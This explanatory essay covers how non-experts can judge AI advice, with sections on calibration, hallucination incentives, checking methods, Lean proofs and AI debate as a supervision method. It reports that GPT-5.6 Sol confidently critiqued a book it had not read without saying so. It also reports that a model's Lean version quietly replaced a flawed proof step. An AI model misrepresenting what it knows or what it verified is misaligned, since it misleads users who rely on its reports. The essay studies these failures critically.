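Readers with Gell-Mann amnesia forget a source's mistakes too soon, but people can also read too much into the mistakes of an AI system whose abilities vary between fields. A lawyer who finds an error about leases learns something about the system's knowledge of leases. How much she can infer about its knowledge of medicine depends on how closely its abilities in the two fields are related, which she may know little about.

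*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises studies of older forecasting programs in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after both made the same mistakes. In other studies, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, so people do not always distrust machines. One of those studies also found that experts may discount an algorithm's advice more than laypeople do.

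He and colleagues tested whether people who overrate themselves use AI too little. They gave 249 people logic questions and let them change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system that was correct about two-thirds of the time. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

| Participants' estimate of their score | Right answers | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing |
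|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% |

Overall, participants got 57 per cent right, so they would have done better on average by always following the AI. The researchers conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely on AI too little. But they sorted participants by subtracting actual scores from estimated ones, which causes the same problem as in the study of teaching assistants' English. Ignoring good advice lowers a person's actual score, and that alone could have put people in the bottom row of the table, however they rated themselves.

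Some participants then worked through four more questions with the right answers explained. Afterwards, their estimates were off by an average of 1.1 questions out of six, down from 1.7. But the scores of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73 to 55 per cent. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made these people feel superior to the AI. Regression to the mean would also lower their scores, because the researchers had selected a group that did unusually well in the first round.

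Participants in this experiment chose an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas those in the study by Fernandes and colleagues consulted ChatGPT first. People may find it harder to give up an answer they have committed to, which could partly explain why one group used AI too little and the other trusted it too much. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different systems in different years.

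The same person can trust an AI system too much and also reject its correct answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were too confident in the models on exam questions and agreed with them 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model was right in 39 per cent. Fernandes and colleagues found that participants overrated ChatGPT but scored slightly lower than it did alone, so they must sometimes have rejected its correct answers.

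People who cannot tell which of an AI system's answers are wrong can be expected both to accept wrong answers, which is overreliance, and to reject right ones. Suppose a system answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 90 of its answers at random. On average, she accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. If a warning about AI mistakes leads her to accept only 60 at random, she accepts 12 wrong answers on average but rejects 32 right ones. To make fewer errors of both kinds, she would have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

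The two errors can cost the tenant the same amount. Suppose a newer system tells her that her lease requires two months' notice. If she ignores the warning because a friend once got a foolish answer from a chatbot, she will owe the same two months' rent as if the system had never mentioned it.

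## Whether AI systems recognise their own ignorance

Declining to answer because one does not know is called abstention. If a system abstained at the right moments, a novice would not need to be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose again that a system would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If it abstained on 15 of the 20 it would get wrong, and also on 5 of the 80 it would get right, a user who believed every answer it gave would accept 5 wrong answers instead of 20.

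A model can recognise its ignorance in this sense without being conscious. Its confidence, or its decision to abstain, only has to depend on how likely its answer is to be right.

### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a model is that the tenant's notice period is two months. There are three common methods:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the question has lettered options, the researcher can read off the probability of "B". This is harder with open questions, because "two months" and "a two-month period" are the same answer and share the probability between them.
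- **A stated percentage.** The researcher asks the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is itself generated text and may not match the token probabilities.
- **Agreement.** The researcher asks the same question several times. If seven out of ten answers are "two months", the model's confidence is 70 per cent. This method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

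In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the answers would have helped to reveal that the model didn't know, since a single date would have looked like knowledge.

All three methods can produce a probability for each answer, so researchers can score models with the same measures of calibration and discrimination that they use for people, including the Brier score. They often also report the expected calibration error, which they calculate by sorting the answers by confidence into groups, often ten, and averaging the gaps between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. Researchers can also use agreement as a simple test, where the model abstains if its answers to the same question differ,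 and count how many wrong and right answers this removes.

### What the early experiments found

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the answer probabilities of T5, a Google model, were poorly calibrated. But *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became significantly worse. The models were therefore better at weighing the options given than at recognising that the right answer might be missing.

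For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to "True" helped separate right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and programming. This method worked better if the researchers first showed the model several other answers it had given to the same question.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer, which resembles the feeling of knowing in people. The training target for each question was the share of the model's own sampled answers that were correct. Models learned to do this well for the kind of question they had trained on but, like people, judged their own ability less reliably on unfamiliar tasks. The estimates of models trained only on trivia still partly distinguished the mathematics and programming problems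 the models would solve from those they would not, but were poorly calibrated.

A model might predict its own success well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different texts. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions partly reflected the particular model and not just the difficulty of the questions.

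Later training can make the probabilities less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) but less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single statistical adjustment corrected much of this miscalibration in their own models. As with Ben's percentages, such a correction can help only if the original numbers still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

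### Why training produces confident errors

Models often state falsehoods that sound plausible, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that these begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A model that produces only true statements must in effect tell true statements from false ones. One can therefore turn any model into a classifier, by counting a statement as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability.
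2. Now test this classifier on a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors. If it often fails, the model must also produce many errors when it writes.
3. Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but nothing in other people's birthdays helps it work out a birthday it has never seen.
4. It will therefore produce errors about such facts, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

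The exact result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is very small. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If a classifier cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones, it misclassifies half of the statements, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100 per cent, as one would expect from guessing.

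In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a rough measure of what the model has not learned. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appear once in a sample to estimate how many have not appeared at all.

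Even so, a finished system need not hallucinate. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never do so. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues which concludes that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. But the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer, which would seem to include an honest "I don't know".

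### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce these errors. Kalai and colleagues think the errors persist because of how most tests score answers. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A model that is 10 per cent sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should guess. The same is true at any confidence above zero. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing at 10 per cent confidence scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so abstaining is better.

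If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a guess at 10% confidence | Value of a guess at 60% confidence | Abstaining is better below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | never |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
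| 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | 90% |

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

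The older o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini if only right answers count, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score −51 on a scale from −100 to 100, and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4, slightly worse than the 0 it would have got by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks should penalise errors and state the penalty in each question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

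The incentive they describe is real, but it is hard to say how much hallucination it causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another cause. Many developers train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Changing the benchmarks would not change those preferences. Developers also don't have to maximise benchmark accuracy. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was 2 percentage points less accurate than o4-mini on this test.

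### A Dunning-Kruger effect in models

If models resemble people, the weakest ones should overestimate themselves the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested this by giving six models, from the small Mistral 7B and Phi-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Most languages had 1,000 questions, but the rare language Ceylon had only 90.

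The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They asked each model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 1. They also showed it pairs of questions, asked which it was more confident of answering, and turned these choices into a score using methods for ranking chess and video-game players. They calculated overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

The paper reports that weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its results. Models were more overconfident in programming languages where they did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and were well calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript. The researchers conclude that overconfidence increases with a language's rarity, and report correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 with three popularity rankings. However, the table describes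 these as correlations with confidence, which is a different measure.

Other figures in the paper are also hard to interpret. One table gives a positive correlation between performance and overestimation, which would mean that better performers overestimate themselves more, the reverse of the main claim. That table measures overestimation as stated confidence minus relative confidence, which differs from the paper's definition. It also gives identical correlations for the six models and the 37 languages, which is probably a mistake.

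The statistical objection to the human studies applies here too. Suppose a model states 85 per cent confidence whatever the language. If it gets 90 per cent of the Python questions right and 50 per cent of the COBOL questions, it is underconfident by 5 points in Python and overconfident by 35 in COBOL. The researchers also stretched the scores from paired questions to run from 0 to 1. The question a strong model is least confident about therefore gets a score near 0 even if the model would almost certainly answer it correctly, so strong models will tend to look underconfident and weak ones overconfident.

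Regression to the mean caused by luck matters less here than in the human studies. With 1,000 questions per language, luck would rarely change a score by more than about 3 percentage points, though it could change the score for Ceylon by about 10 points. The models also did not have to guess how they ranked against others, a task that caused much of the students' error at Cornell.

These results therefore do not show that weak models are also worse at judging their own answers. To show that, researchers would have to test whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones as well in COBOL as in Python, which the paper does not do. The paper leaves open whether the effect is statistical. Either way, a programmer who does not know COBOL has a problem if the model sounds almost as sure in COBOL as in Python.

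### Newer models

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models from late 2025. They also tried a simple form of the agreement method, in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the model kept its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The following percentages come from the paper's scores with and without a penalty for errors.

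| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained often. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to use it.

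The researchers then told the models the penalty for errors. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. The models ran with their default settings, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the four companies.

More recent results come from Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience index adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and does not penalise models for declining to answer. A score of zero means that a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. The benchmark has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields including law, health and business, according to the article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

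Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33 points, while GPT-5.5 had 20. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis put that model first with 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind with 43. Subtracting a model's index from its percentage of right answers gives a rough percentage of wrong ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
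|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 10 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because it gave more right answers, even though it also gave slightly more wrong ones. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 73 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for Gemini and 86 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra did better in this respect. The third most accurate entry got 65 per cent right and GPT-6 Astra was no more accurate, so its index of 44 implies that at most about 21 per cent of its answers were wrong. The benchmark may have changed between the two rankings, so small differences mean little.

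The best models have therefore become more knowledgeable, and a user who believes all their answers will be wrong less often. The evidence that they are better at abstaining is weaker. About a quarter of the answers Claude Fable 5.1 gave to these questions were wrong, though the questions are much harder than most that people ask.

A low rate of hallucination is not enough by itself either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the later ranking, at 1 per cent. OpenAI's example of a question in Māori may explain why. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough. The same is true of an outsider who has never heard of "estoppel" and a law student who half remembers it.

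### The *Doctor Fry* test

An informal test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 shows how a model can hide a gap in its knowledge that it should mention. The tester bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's biography of an English headmaster. The book was published in 1977 in a run of 2,000 copies, and the tester found no digital version. He told the model that he had just read the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham, and asked what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

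The model replied that the description was "slightly generous". It had found online that Fry played for his school's cricket team in 1869 and 1870, and it suggested that Winterbottom exaggerated because he admired Fry. The tester, who had read the book, says almost nothing in the reply matched what Winterbottom wrote. The model never mentioned, at any reasoning level he chose, that it had no access to the text. When he added a request for humility, one version did, but the others mostly just called their conclusions "cautious" or "tentative".

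This test was one question about one book. The tester has not published the passage because he wants to reuse it, so nobody else can easily check how wrong the model was. Its replies still make clear that it failed to say it had not read the book.

The model may have failed because it could not tell that it lacked the text. It had found true facts about Fry, and these may have produced a plausible answer, much as related memories do in people. Or perhaps it could tell, but training had taught it not to say so. The tester thinks the difference matters little in practice, since the user gets an unreliable answer in both cases. It does matter for the remedy, because better incentives could help if training discourages a model from admitting ignorance, but not if the model cannot tell that it is ignorant.

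The experiment with repeated answers suggests that models make both kinds of error. The check removed most of GPT-5's wrong answers, so comparing answers could reveal errors that a single answer did not. The remaining errors were consistent enough to pass the check, so asking again would not have exposed them. Only one version of GPT-5.6 Sol admitted its lack of access, but it shows that the model could sometimes report this gap when prompted.

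### When every sentence is true

These tests would not have caught the mistake in the answer the tenant received. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains a falsehood, and this one contained none. They even list omitting details as one way a model can signal uncertainty. That is sensible if the details are doubtful, but a model could be perfectly calibrated about every sentence it wrote to her and still leave out the notice rule.

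The rule also depends on where she lives, which she may not have told the system, and a careful adviser would have asked. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks give no credit for clarifying questions, so a model that asked where her flat was would have scored the same as one that gave a wrong answer.

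## How a novice can check an answer or an adviser

An AI system may not warn the tenant that its answer is incomplete, so she needs her own way to check it. Methods quicker than studying law replace part of the knowledge she lacks with something easier to get, and each is only as reliable as that substitute.

### Training one's own judgement

People usually don't know how often they are right when they feel sure. Calibration training teaches them this by having them answer questions, state their confidence, see their results and try again.

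Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested calibration training on 54 current and recent students at a petroleum engineering school. The students answered general knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving a range that they were 80 per cent sure contained the right number. About half of them then received a document with evidence of how overconfident they had been and advice to give wider ranges. The share of the trained group's ranges that contained the right answer rose from 42 to 59 per cent, a better result than the untrained group's but still well short of 80 per cent.

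However, the trained students did no better than the untrained ones on questions about petroleum engineering. Their result rose from 42 to 50 per cent, so some of the gain may have carried over, but the trial was too small to settle this. Petroleum engineering was also the students' own subject, so the trial does not show whether the training helps in a field the trainee has never studied.

Other research is mixed on whether the gains carry over. According to Babadimas and colleagues, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that training on one task improved calibration on similar tasks but not on dissimilar ones. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) reports more encouraging results from 153 business students who forecast American college football results over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced overconfidence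 and improved Brier scores, though the researchers describe the study as exploratory.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared two kinds of feedback. Telling people how well they had judged made them less overconfident but no better at discriminating between right and wrong answers. Teaching them about the subject improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident. Calibration training might therefore persuade the tenant to be 60 per cent sure of the AI system's answer instead of 90, but it would not show her what was wrong with the answer. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition, but the tenant ends leases too rarely to get much feedback or repetition.

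An easier technique is to look for reasons one might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people choose an answer and then write down a reason for or against it. Writing a reason against the answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing a reason for it did not, presumably because they had already thought of reasons for it.

This technique helps people use knowledge they already have. If the tenant asks herself how she could move out and still owe money, she may remember a gym that charged her for an extra month because she cancelled late. That would be enough to make her ask about notice. But if nothing comes to mind, she may conclude that the answer is complete.

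She would probably do better to try this before reading the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI systems, reports that it is hard to help judges who can see the output of a system they know is usually right.

### Testing the adviser in a familiar field

The tenant may be an expert in another field, such as bookkeeping. She can ask the AI system questions about that field and see what kinds of mistakes it makes. *Avoid the AI Expertise Trap* (Miessler, 2026) recommends keeping a set of difficult questions from one's own field for this purpose, because an AI system sounds cleverer the further a topic is from what one knows. The post is an opinion and gives no data, but it fits the evidence that novices are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

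The test replaces a track record in housing law, which she cannot assess. She might find that the system gets its sums right but leaves out filing deadlines unless she asks about them. She would then have reason to suspect that its legal answers omit deadlines too. She learns much less about how often it is wrong about leases, because the abilities of AI systems are uneven. The test could even mislead her if the system is excellent at bookkeeping.

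A track record is more useful when the next task resembles the earlier ones. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data suggest that a high proportion are very accurate. Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing its next prediction. Somebody who has found a chatbot reliable for bookkeeping does not have the same reason to believe its answers about law.

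She could also ask for predictions in the field itself and score them. Suppose an adviser says that a landlord is 80 per cent likely to return a deposit within a month. Anyone can later check whether that happened, without knowing any law, and the Brier score measures the accuracy of a series of such predictions. But few tenants will see the outcomes of even ten predictions, and ten are too few to judge an adviser reliably. An adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time will get at least eight out of ten right about one time in six, while one who is right 80 per cent of the time will get fewer than eight right about one time in three. Good predictions about deposits are also weak evidence that an adviser knows about notice.

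### Asking again

A novice can ask a model the same question several times without knowing anything about the subject. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though the novice cannot tell which. Kalai and colleagues' experiment with repeated questions showed that this exposes many wrong answers but not the mistakes that a model makes every time.

Asking the AI system the same question several times can also reveal omissions. If it mentions the notice rule in one answer out of five on average, and the answers are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five answers will mention the rule. Repetition will not reveal the rule if the system never mentions it.

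Asking a different question is a better check than rewording the same one. "Can I leave early?" and "Am I allowed to end my lease before June?" will probably get much the same reply. The tenant could instead write that a landlord is demanding rent from someone who has already moved out, and ask on what grounds the landlord might be right. Because this question asks for rules that count against her, the system is more likely to mention notice, but it can't do so if it has no information about that rule.

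### Borrowing a standard of completeness

A checklist can show a novice what a complete answer should cover. If a tenants' charity lists "notice" among the things to settle before moving out, a tenant can see when an AI system's answer omits it, even if she doesn't know how long the notice period is.

The best-known uses of checklists are in surgery and aviation, where they remind trained people of steps they already know. Those uses are not good evidence that a novice can judge an adviser with a checklist. She still has to find a list that applies where she lives and trust whoever wrote it. If she asks the same AI system to write the list, it may leave out notice again.

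A second adviser can also fill gaps the first leaves, unless both have the same ones. Suppose two AI systems each leave out the notice rule half the time. If their omissions are independent, both will leave it out only 25 per cent of the time, but if they always omit it in the same cases, asking the second system does not help her. Language models learn from much the same text, so some overlap is likely.

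In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared panels of different AI models with panels of copies of one model. Each panel judged claims about science and technology. The researchers told some members of each panel to start from a true view of the topic and others from a false one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in panels of seven drawn from five models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

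In the panels of copies, outnumbered members gave up a right answer 17 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9 per cent of the time. In the mixed panels, outnumbered members gave up a right answer 11 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 28 per cent of the time. The researchers had also given members of the mixed panels different demographic backgrounds, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference. Still, the tenant would do better to consult another company's system than to ask the same one again in a new window.

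She could also take the answer to a housing lawyer and ask only what is missing. Reading one page takes a lawyer much less time than advising her from the beginning, and a lawyer who often deals with departing tenants would probably see at once that the page doesn't cover giving notice. This makes expert help cheaper, but she still has to find a real expert.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

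Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, so a novice can verify them without having to trust the adviser. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right.

A novice can partly check a computer program by testing it. Suppose a tenant who cannot read code asks an AI system for a program that calculates her rent for part of her last month. At 900 pounds a month, 15 days of a 30-day month should cost 450 pounds, and the program gives 450. However, it divides the monthly rent by 30 in every month, so it would charge her 930 pounds for the whole of a 31-day month. She will discover this only if she thinks to test a month that doesn't have 30 days. Testing also cannot show whether her lease lets her pay by the day.

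Mathematical proofs can be very hard to check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. His proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of work the referees could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to check it by computer.

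Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, can help a novice check a mathematical claim. Someone writes the statement and its proof in Lean, and the computer checks that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. If the proof passes, even a reader who can't follow it has strong evidence that the formal statement is true.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign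 error and revised 14 others.

Even specialists found the collection hard to assess. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

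Lean does not check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is the unproven claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone trying to state it in Lean might write that for every number n there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by *at most* 2. This allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows immediately from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think that the conjecture had been proved.

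Mistakes in formal statements are common enough that people organise to correct them. *Formal Conjectures*, an entry in Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, describes a collection of formally stated conjectures and includes a request for users to report and fix wrong statements.

Formal proofs still save readers much work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August 2026, in a 249-page document. A mathematician can find out whether those results are true by checking only that the formal statements and definitions are the intended ones. But a novice cannot do even that without knowing what the statements are supposed to mean.

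A written proof and its Lean version may also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the factorisation gives −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

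Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a model had shown that solutions to these equations can break down. In one step, the written paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five, so the paper claims more than Lean confirmed. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but much more to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or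 build on it.

No computer can check the tenant's answer like this, because nobody has written her housing law in a formal language. The closest substitute is for her to ask the AI system for the exact section of the statute that supports its answer, and look it up on an official website. She would struggle to find the right section herself, but she can read it fairly easily. If the section does not exist or does not support the answer, she has caught an error. If it does support the answer, she still does not know whether another section requires notice.

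### Debate before a non-expert judge

In a debate, an opponent looks for the flaws that the novice cannot see. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The experiments usually work as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. They assign each answer to an AI debater, often two copies of the same model.
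3. The debaters argue for a fixed number of rounds and can reply to each other's earlier arguments.
4. A judge who is not an expert reads the debate and chooses an answer.

The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers often compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Khan and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early success with debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters argued over questions about short stories that they could read but the judges could not. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, reports that human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. AI judges were more accurate when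 the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

These conditions favoured debate because the debaters had the whole story in front of them and the judges had a lot to gain from hearing about it. Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work notes that short debates failed to help judges in 2022, and that a 2024 study found debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no extra information.

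Later experiments covered topics that judges already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which included people with differing beliefs about COVID-19, debate improved accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges in each condition began with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer before and after.

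| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, votes combined and weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Both improvements with debate are larger than one would expect from chance. But with two possible answers, 58 per cent is not much better than guessing. The percentages imply 92 single judges, and a group that size guessing at random would do at least as well about 9 per cent of the time. Debate corrected some false beliefs in this experiment but did not make novices reliable judges.

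The judges' confidence was a more useful guide to whether they were right. In the groups that read debates, including those who later discussed them with other people, 61 per cent of judgements were right. When judges rated their confidence at 75 out of 100 or higher, 74 per cent of their judgements were right. A novice can therefore do somewhat better by acting on a debate only when she is very sure of her judgement, although about a quarter of those confident judgements were wrong.

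Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. A tenant who asked a weaker AI system to judge the debate for her could end up worse off than if the system had answered alone.

Debate may also become less effective as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which a weaker AI system had to supervise a stronger one in four games, including debate. For a given gap in ability, debate worked better than the other three, but all four worked less well as the stronger system improved.

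The tenant could hold a rough debate by asking one AI system to argue that she can leave and owe nothing more, and another to argue that she would still owe rent. She does not have to know about notice to set this up. The second system has to find a reason why she would owe rent, and the notice rule is the best one available. If it has information about the rule, it will probably mention it, and she can then look it up. If neither system has that information, they may argue about cleaning and unpaid bills instead, and she could be convinced by whichever argued better.
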